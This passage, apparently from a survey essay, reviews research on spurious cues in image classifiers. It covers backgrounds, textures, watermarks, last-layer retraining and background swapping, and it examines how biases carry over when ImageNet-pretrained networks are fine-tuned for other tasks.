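The two had similar effective robustness, and both were more robust than ImageNet models of comparable accuracy. Changing the wording of the text at test time made little difference in more than a hundred trials. Networks trained on ImageNet by comparing images, using objectives related to CLIP's, showed little effective robustness.

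The number of images doesn't explain the gain either. Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full dataset, and accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images collected by Google lay slightly below the line. On ImageNetV2, the best result from extra data in their study was still a drop of 7.5 points, compared with an expected 8.6.

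Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse training images, and that captions matter mainly because they make such collections easy to assemble. Their experiments are strong evidence that the choice of images matters more than the captions, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because the two collections differ in other ways and the team did not vary diversity alone.

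In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared methods for selecting a subset of the training data, using ten datasets with known spurious cues. Some methods weakened the link between cue and class by favouring difficult examples, but models trained on these subsets were not reliably more robust. Models with similar average accuracy could also differ greatly in accuracy on rare combinations of class and cue.

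Comparisons from 2026 show how much the benefit of web data depends on the task. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, tested three large models without any training on the tasks. They used Waterbirds, where 95% of training pictures of each kind of bird have the matching land or water background, and Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. The score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever tested combination of class and background the model handles worst:

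| Model | Waterbirds | Spawrious (one of the hard versions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 74.9% | 51.3% |
| CLIP | 31.5% | 79.9% |
| SAM3, which outlines objects named in text | 38.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6% | 73.8% |

CLIP was much better than the ResNet-50 with dogs and much worse with birds. The researchers suggest that dogs are common in web data and that these breeds are not strongly linked there to particular backgrounds. The bird labels may also partly explain the results, since "landbird" and "waterbird" name habitats, and a model that matches pictures to words could reasonably treat the background as relevant. Qwen3-VL did considerably worse on Waterbirds without the instruction to ignore the background.

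### Retraining only the final layer

A network that classifies images by their background may still have learned to recognise the object. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds. When every training bird had its matching background, worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost as high as a network trained on grey backgrounds, so it had learned features of the bird but gave the background too much weight.

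This suggests a cheap fix:

1. Train the network in the usual way, then discard its final layer.
2. Freeze everything else, so that each image always produces the same feature vector h.
3. Collect a small set of images in which the cue does not predict the class, for example with equally many waterbirds on land and on water.
4. Fit new weights wₖ and constants bₖ to the feature vectors of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero.

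On Waterbirds, the researchers repeated the last step on ten balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helped as much with ordinary pictures.

They then applied the method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Retraining its final layer on objects with random backgrounds made it more accurate on pictures with random, black or painted backgrounds. When half of the retraining images were unaltered, accuracy on the original photographs fell only slightly. The gain on ImageNet-R was small, probably because those pictures differ from photographs in more than their backgrounds.

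For texture, they retrained the final layer on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs from the original shape and texture study, either alone or together with ordinary ones:

| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 76.0% | 23.8% | 39.8% |
| Final layer retrained, stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 24.6% | 36.7% |
| Final layer retrained, both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 27.2% | 40.7% |
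| Whole network trained, stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 26.9% | 38.1% |
| Whole network trained on both, then ordinary | 20.5% | 76.8% | 25.6% | 42.3% |

Retraining on both kinds of image lowered the ImageNet score by 1.5 points and raised the ImageNet-R score by 3.4, but it moved shape bias only a small part of the way to the 81.4% of the network trained entirely on stylised images. The network in the last row outperformed the ordinary one on all three test sets even though its shape bias was no higher, which adds to the earlier doubts about whether shape bias causes robustness.

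The method depends on the images used for retraining. Roder and Schweighofer repeated it on Waterbirds without any images of birds in mismatched settings for training or retraining, and worst-group accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 15.1%. The network may well have learned features of the birds themselves, but no image in the retraining set showed that these predicted the label better than the setting did.

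The frozen layers must also contain the features the new final layer needs. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in small pictures with four artificial cues, each of which matched the class 95% of the time. Retraining the whole network on images in which all four cues varied at random gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.3%. Retraining only the final layer gave 19.0%, apparently because the first round of training had not produced good features for the animals.

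### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that a watermark is a cue for the class "carton". Many of the class's training images have Chinese characters across the middle that name a carton factory or a contact person there. None of its validation images has this watermark, and an ordinary ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation images.

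To test for the cue, the researchers made ImageNet-W by laying a transparent watermark over every validation image, with the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The average probability it gave "carton" across all images rose by 7.6 points, which is probably too little to explain the whole 26.7-point loss. The watermark also covers part of the object, which may have caused some of the other errors.

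Web-scale training reduced the watermark's effect but did not remove it. Adding the watermark lowered a large CLIP model's overall accuracy by 4.4 points and raised its accuracy on cartons by 12. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train versions of CLIP, so more web data can supply more examples of the same cue. But the watermark rarely made CLIP label other objects as cartons, and it raised the average probability of "carton" by only about 0.01 points.

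Other web-trained models improved on one cue and got worse on another. SWAG is a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. With a simple ImageNet classifier added, its accuracy fell by 19.8 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 50.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone, but its background gap was 10.4 points instead of 5.4. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced that gap to 4.4 points, so the gap depends on how a model is adapted to ImageNet as well as on its original data.

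### When one fix strengthens another cue

Li and colleagues also retrained the final layer of a ResNet-50 with alterations aimed at one cue at a time. All columns after the first give changes in percentage points, and smaller is better:

| Alteration in retraining | ImageNet | Loss with watermark | Carton gain with watermark | Loss on stylised images | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
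| Watermarks added | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures repainted | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds swapped | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each alteration reduced reliance on the cue it targeted, but repainting textures or swapping backgrounds made the watermark a stronger cue for cartons. Repainting can leave the watermark's characters intact or even make them stand out more. The researchers compare the problem to Whac-A-Mole, an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

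The increases on ImageNet are small. The class "carton" has only 50 validation images, so the rise from 30 to 36 points comes from three photographs. The researchers' stronger evidence comes from UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in which they pasted cars onto city or country scenes, with another object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The scene and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of training pictures. This table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, when one or both did not match:

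| Training | Unusual scene | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, scene labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

GroupDRO gives extra weight in training to the combinations that the model handles worst. With labels only for the scene, it made the model much less sensitive to scenes but more than doubled the drop in performance caused by an unusual object. Performance still improved on pictures in which both the scene and the object were unusual.

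Alavi explains both effects with a simple additive model. Say the car itself adds 1 to the score of the correct class, and the scene and the object each add 2 when they match and subtract 2 when they don't. A positive total gives the right answer:

| Picture | Both cues in use | Scene ignored | Both ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unusual scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unusual object | 1 | −1 | 1 |
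| Both unusual | −3 | −1 | 1 |

When the model uses both cues, a matching scene offsets a misleading accompanying object, and the model answers correctly. Training it to ignore the scene removes that support, so it now gets these pictures wrong, although the worst score rises from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another cue never makes the worst group less accurate, though it can harm other groups. Not every cue has to be removed, because the model answers correctly for every combination once the labeled object outweighs all the remaining cues together.

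Networks trained on composites of real photographs behaved as predicted. Alavi pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a stock-photo watermark as another cue. Training with varied backgrounds lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Varying the watermark too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The average changes for a CLIP transformer were also in the predicted directions.

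Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, is meant to avoid the trade-off by training a separate final layer for each alteration. Another classifier estimates which alteration a test image resembles, and the layers' answers are weighted by that estimate. The method did best on most measures in both tables, but its training alterations closely resemble the tests. On ImageNet-R, which it was not trained for, the loss in accuracy fell only from 56.2 to 54.9 points. The cues must also be known in advance, as they must for SpuFix, which subtracts known components from a class's score.

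### Automating the swaps and marking irrelevant pixels

Earlier training on random backgrounds made networks less dependent on the background, but researchers had to cut out every object. Roder and Schweighofer automated most of that work. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds). A small network learns from these to find the object in the remaining pictures, and an inpainting program fills the holes left in the backgrounds. During training, the method repeatedly pastes objects onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes, so the background no longer predicts the label.

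On Waterbirds with no mismatched pictures in the training set, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training and 79.1% for the best earlier method tested. Filling the hole with the picture's average colour worked nearly as well as using the inpainting program. Leaving parts of the bird in the background did much more harm, because those parts could end up behind a bird of the other class.

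The datasets in this study have two to four classes, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where the cue is often a separate object such as a feeder or a flag. Swapping backgrounds removes a feeder only if the small network treats it as background.

Alavi tested the effects of errors in automatic edits. When only the backgrounds varied, putting the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the training pictures cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. An image generator's edits rarely damaged the bird but often left the type of background unchanged. On Waterbirds, training with generated edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.0%, compared with 93.5% for exact swaps.

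Another approach leaves the images alone and penalises the network for responding to the wrong pixels. For each training image x, a mask m contains 1 for pixels that a person or program has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. If f(x) is the network's output, its gradient ∇f(x) gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Training then minimises

loss = ordinary error + λ ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can lower this loss by becoming less sensitive to the marked pixels.

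A small gradient at one image doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the marked pixels, because gradients can change sharply after an invisible change to the image. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient they can find after small changes to those pixels. Their method made about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier ones, and worked even when only a fifth of the training examples had masks. The largest image network they used was a ResNet-18. The penalty covers only small changes, so it doesn't directly test what the network would do if a whole feeder disappeared.

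### What a test of one cue can establish

Changing one cue and keeping the rest of the picture the same can show that a model uses that cue. A small loss of accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may compensate by using other cues. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by 15.3 points with an unusual scene and 11.2 points with an unusual object, but it fell by 69.2 points with both, far more than the 26.5 points obtained by adding the separate losses.

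Redundant cues become harder to detect as their number grows. Alavi gave a network eight redundant cues and randomised them one at a time. In three of five runs, counting changed answers detected none of the eight. Measuring changes in the network's output scores, even when the answer stayed the same, revealed all eight. A benchmark that records only accuracy can therefore miss a cue that the model uses in every picture.

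A fix's success on the cues tested does not show how it affects other cues. After Alavi trained networks to ignore four of the eight cues, accuracy on pictures in which only the other four were misleading fell by an average of 42.4 points.

 The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that avoiding known shortcuts doesn't show that a model uses meaningful features instead.

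Alavi also derives a statistical limit on a model's error under tested changes to its images, but the limit doesn't extend to cues outside those changes. Testing combinations of cues would be more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with every added cue. If each cue can either match or mismatch the class, two cues give four combinations and eight give 256. These tests would still not cover cues that nobody has noticed.

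## What ImageNet pretraining passes on to other tasks

Many people use networks pretrained on ImageNet for tasks outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as finding diseased leaves or faulty welds, because they have too few labelled pictures to train a network from scratch. The pretrained weights carry over the features the network learned from ImageNet, which could include watermarks and scenery as well as edges and fur.

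### Why the features are useful elsewhere

Networks trained on photographs nearly always have similar first layers. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes how these layers respond to edges at particular angles and to patches of colour, which are useful in almost any picture. The last layer is specific to the training classes, and the features change from general to specialised somewhere in between. Yosinski and colleagues found that features transfer less well the more the two tasks differ, but features from a distant task can still be better than random ones.

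Engineers usually train a network for a new task in one of three ways. With frozen features, they keep the pretrained weights fixed and train only a new final layer. For a ResNet-50 and ten new classes, that means fitting 2,048 × 10 + 10 = 20,490 parameters, which is feasible with a few hundred images. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the other roughly 23.5 million weights, usually in small steps. Training from scratch uses the same architecture but starts from random weights.

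*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared frozen features, full fine-tuning and training from scratch, using 16 CNN designs on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images. Full fine-tuning beat frozen features in 179 of the 192 combinations of design and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. With the training data cut to between 47 and 800 images, frozen features did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Fine-tuning was also much faster than training from scratch, with one network coming close to its best result after an average of 1,151 training steps, compared with 19,531 from random weights.

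### How pretraining became standard

At the ImageNet workshop in 2012, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's victory had implications for other tasks, especially finding objects in PASCAL VOC images. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) addressed this question with a system called R-CNN in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. In R-CNN, a separate program proposes about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object. A CNN pretrained on ImageNet-1k turns each region into 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier for each class uses those numbers to score the region.

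Detection scores are usually reported as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On PASCAL VOC 2010, an earlier system that used the same region proposals as R-CNN but hand-designed features scored 35.1. R-CNN scored 50.2, or 53.7 with an extra step that corrects the boxes. Fine-tuning the CNN on PASCAL's own pictures added about 8 points.

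Frozen features also worked well. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a simple classifier on the features of an AlexNet, using 30 pictures per class from Caltech101. It reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for a combination of five hand-designed features and 65.5% for a small CNN trained without ImageNet. The team released its software and weights, so other groups could use the features without training a large network themselves. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) called ImageNet pretraining the de facto standard for a wide range of vision problems, from estimating human poses to writing captions.

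### How much of ImageNet the features need

Researchers credited this success variously to the number of images, the number of classes, and the need to tell similar classes apart. Huh and colleagues tested these explanations by pretraining AlexNet on reduced or relabelled versions of ImageNet-1k, then fine-tuning it to detect objects in PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Pretraining data | Detection score (mAP) |
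|---|---|
| All classes, about 1,000 images each | 58.3 |
| All classes, 500 images each | 57.0 |
| All classes, 250 images each | 54.6 |
| All images, merged into 127 broad classes | 55.5 |
| 771 classes, leaving out those in PASCAL VOC | 57.8 |
| Places, a dataset of scenes | 53.8 |
| None (random weights, from an earlier study) | 41.3 |

Pretraining on half of ImageNet's images gave about 92% of the benefit over starting from random weights. Leaving out the classes that are also in PASCAL made almost no difference, so the network could learn features that help to find buses without seeing labelled buses. The network trained on 127 broad classes was never trained to tell dog breeds apart, yet its features distinguished ImageNet's finer classes only about 15% less accurately than the features of a network trained on those finer classes.

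Adding data and classes raised scores on ImageNet itself much more than scores on the new tasks. The researchers used only AlexNet, and they acknowledge that PASCAL's photographs may be too similar to ImageNet's to be a demanding test.

### When training from scratch catches up

A network that starts from random weights has to learn edges and textures as well as the task, so a comparison with equally short training favours the pretrained network. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, gave both kinds of network more time. They trained detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per picture. After 180,000 steps on the full dataset, a pretrained ResNet-50 led by 40.3 points to 36.8. After 540,000 steps the lead was gone. The researchers then reduced the amount of data:

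| COCO training images | Pretrained on ImageNet | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 or more images, pretraining saved time but did not improve the final result. With fewer, it improved the result greatly. For these smaller sets, the researchers had chosen training settings to suit the pretrained network. Choosing them to suit the network trained from scratch raised that network's score with 1,000 images from 3.5 to 5.4, still far behind the pretrained one. Training from scratch also never caught up on PASCAL VOC, which has about 15,000 training images, so the number of images is not the only factor. The researchers suspect that PASCAL VOC's pictures contain too few objects, about 2.3 each.

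Medical images are a harder test because they look very different from ImageNet's. In photographs of the retina, a few tiny red dots can signal disease, whereas an ImageNet picture usually has one obvious subject. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease, using about 200,000 photographs. Pretraining raised a ResNet-50's AUC only slightly, from 96.4% to 96.7%. A CNN with less than a twentieth as many weights scored 95.8% with or without pretraining, although it was far worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

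With only 5,000 photographs, pretraining raised the ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%, but a smaller CNN's only from 93.6% to 93.9%. Much of the benefit therefore came from making an oversized network usable with little data. The networks reused ImageNet features mostly in the lowest layers. Part of the benefit came from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from features, since new random weights with the same scale also made training much faster. *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) attributes the small gains to the mismatch between natural and medical images, but the results for the smaller CNNs suggest that network size matters as well.

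### Do better ImageNet models help with other tasks?

Kornblith and colleagues found that network designs with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on their 12 datasets. The correlation was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with full fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. For networks trained from scratch it was 0.55, rising to 0.86 on the larger datasets, so a design that works well on ImageNet can be useful even without the weights learned there.

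The 0.99 correlation depends on training all the designs on ImageNet in the same way. With weights published by different teams, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. The researchers traced this to four training settings, including label smoothing, which stops a network from becoming too certain of one class. These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1%, but their effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between the best and worst designs.

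Pretraining also did very little to help networks distinguish car models or aircraft types. The best network reached 92.7% accuracy on cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when pretrained and fine-tuned. ImageNet has more photographs of cars than the car dataset, but it sorts them into only ten classes, while the car dataset has 196.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 models on six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose. For models above 70% ImageNet accuracy, this table gives the average gain on each task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 10 extra points on ImageNet:

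| Task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in wildlife cameras | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.0 |

Most models scored above 99% on the satellite task, which left little room for improvement. The eye disease task left plenty of room, and stronger changes to the colours and geometry of its training images raised the score by about 3 points, many times the gain from a better ImageNet model.

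Kornblith is an author of both papers, and the second looks for why their results differ. The number of classes doesn't seem to explain it, because repeating the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, again showed a strong correlation. The datasets in the two studies are similar in size, and a model's number of weights predicted performance no better than its ImageNet accuracy did. The remaining difference is where the images came from. All 12 datasets in the first study came from the web, often through the same kind of keyword search that produced ImageNet, while the six in the second came from clinics, microscopes, farms, satellites and wildlife cameras. ImageNot, on which model designs kept their ImageNet ranking, also consists of web images.

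This explanation is plausible, but six datasets are too few to establish it. The largest gain was on microscope images, which look nothing like ImageNet, while ordinary photographs of leaves showed almost no gain. Differences in how the studies report their results also exaggerate the contrast. The correlation of 0.99 is with an average over 12 datasets, which partly cancels out their individual peculiarities. It also uses odds, which magnify small gains near 100%, while the table uses percentage points.

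### A yellow square on the dogs

If fine-tuning leaves useful features in place, it may leave shortcuts in place too. In a linear classifier, for example, the weights follow the same rule as those in a network's final layer, changing in proportion to (y − p)x, where x is now the input itself. Suppose pretraining has given yellow a weight of 3, and none of the new training pictures contains yellow. The entry of x for yellow is then always 0, so its weight stays at 3, and yellow affects the finished classifier's output as much as it did before fine-tuning.

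A deep network is less predictable, because changing the weights for fur may also alter its response to yellow. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, therefore tested the idea with a cue of their own. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which span 118 classes, and left the labels unchanged. They trained a ResNet-18 on these images and another on the original ones, then adapted both to other datasets that contained no squares. Finally they added the square to the test images and measured

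attack success rate = share of correctly classified images that become wrong when the square is added

If a network classifies 900 images correctly and the square makes it fail on 180 of them, the rate is 20%. Comparison with the network pretrained on unaltered images is essential, because a square can cause mistakes just by covering part of the object.

With frozen features, the network pretrained with the square was more easily misled by it on every new dataset. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. ResNet-18 may be an unfavourable case, since the other designs the team tried on CIFAR-10 were more resistant after full fine-tuning. The effect carried over even when only a small share of the dog pictures contained the square. Adding the square to more of them made the original network more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted one.

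The researchers then added the square to the new training data too, equally often in every class, so that it no longer predicted the class. The dependence disappeared after full fine-tuning, but some of it remained when the features were frozen. Frozen features still change when the square is present, and a new final layer can only give less weight to the numbers the square affects, some of which may also be needed to recognise the object.

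Two further experiments used natural cues that the team had deliberately strengthened. In the first, a network learned to separate dogs from cats using pictures in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. After fine-tuning on 485 pictures of each animal without any people, it was still highly sensitive to people, even when fine-tuning could change all its weights. In the second, a network learned to judge age from faces that were mostly old men and young women. It still associated men with old age after full fine-tuning on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of young and old men and women. Balanced data removed the dependence on an artificial square but not on gender.

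### Cues that ImageNet already contains

Salman and colleagues also tested ordinary ImageNet networks, with nothing planted in the training data, by overlaying three patterns on test pictures: a chain-link mesh, a yellow circle and a hat. On ImageNet, these pushed the predictions towards "chainlink fence", "tennis ball" and "cowboy hat" respectively. Although CIFAR-10 has none of these classes, networks fine-tuned on it assigned a disproportionate number of the altered pictures to particular classes, both with frozen features and with full fine-tuning. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not. The mesh had the same effect on datasets of birds, flowers, food and scenes.

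A feature can therefore survive in a task where it has no use. But a chain-link fence does look like a mesh, and a yellow circle is part of a tennis ball, so neither feature is spurious for its ImageNet class, as a feeder is for "hummingbird". The experiments don't test whether feeders, graffiti or snowy backgrounds still affect a network after fine-tuning, or measure how often inherited cues cause mistakes on unedited pictures. It is reasonable to infer from the results for squares and meshes that a network will carry such spurious cues into a new task, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

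The risk from spurious features should be greatest when the cue is missing from the fine-tuning images but appears in later ones. For example, if someone fine-tunes an ImageNet network to distinguish two moth species using specimens photographed on white card, the features that respond to leaves and flowers stay largely untested until the network is given photographs taken in a garden.

### Overwriting a cue with new data

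Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to classify faces as male or female and three others on neutral tasks, such as detecting hats. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 other attributes, and measured whether false alarms were more common for men or for women. The network pretrained on gender was no more biased than the others for seven attributes. It was more biased for the remaining four, but the difference shrank with more fine-tuning data, vanishing at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

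Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped. When women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, one pretrained network's false alarm rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without lowering the AUC, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points but lowered the AUC slightly.

The same approach helped with ImageNet's shortage of pictures from poorer countries. The researchers fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures of household objects and tested them on Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from homes across the world and across a wide range of incomes. When 10% of the fine-tuning pictures came from Dollar Street, a network pretrained on ImageNet had a top-5 accuracy of 8.4%, compared with 13.1% for one pretrained on a more geographically varied dataset. When 20% came from Dollar Street, the ImageNet network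 reached 21.7%.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman's team to frozen layers. That can be only part of the explanation, because the sensitivity to people and to meshes also survived full fine-tuning. A more important difference may be that the images used in that fine-tuning included no people or meshes, whereas all of Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning sets included faces of both sexes, since fine-tuning can correct a response only if the new images trigger it. Salman's age experiment, which used balanced faces, doesn't fit this account, so including the cue in the new data may not always be enough.

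### ImageNet weights in 2026

Supervised pretraining on ImageNet is no longer the obvious way to get the strongest general-purpose features. Self-supervised models such as Meta's DINOv3 learn from much larger collections of unlabelled images, and SigLIP 2, like CLIP, learns from images with captions. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) attributes the shift to the limited size and variety of labelled datasets, but still uses ImageNet weights as the baseline for judging how well DINOv3 finds and outlines defects in ordinary and X-ray images. DINOv3's designers aimed to preserve detail about each part of an image, which matters more for outlining a crack than for classifying a whole image.

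Researchers have also kept using ImageNet's photographs for pretraining after dropping its labels. According to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), researchers compared DINO, the first model in its series, with rival self-supervised methods by pretraining all of them on ImageNet-1k without labels. Using the same images for every method makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the methods.

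For people building their own classifier, ImageNet pretraining still has the practical advantages that He and colleagues listed in 2018: the weights are free, someone else has paid for the pretraining, and fine-tuning is quick. The weights suit a project with a small network, a few thousand labelled pictures and a modest computer. A larger model trained on web images is often more accurate, but the gain depends on the task. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on their six practical datasets, a large CLIP model beat all the ImageNet models on four of them. When they compared models of the same design, CLIP's training data helped with wildlife, proteins and cassava leaves, but not consistently with the other three. The CLIP models dated from 2021, and newer models such as SigLIP 2 may do better.

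Pretraining on a different dataset also changes which spurious cues a model passes on. Web collections contain watermarked cartons too, and an engineer who switches from ImageNet to a web-trained model usually knows less about the training data. With either kind of model, it is worth including pictures in the fine-tuning set that show the likely cues without the class, and adjusting all the weights if there is enough data.
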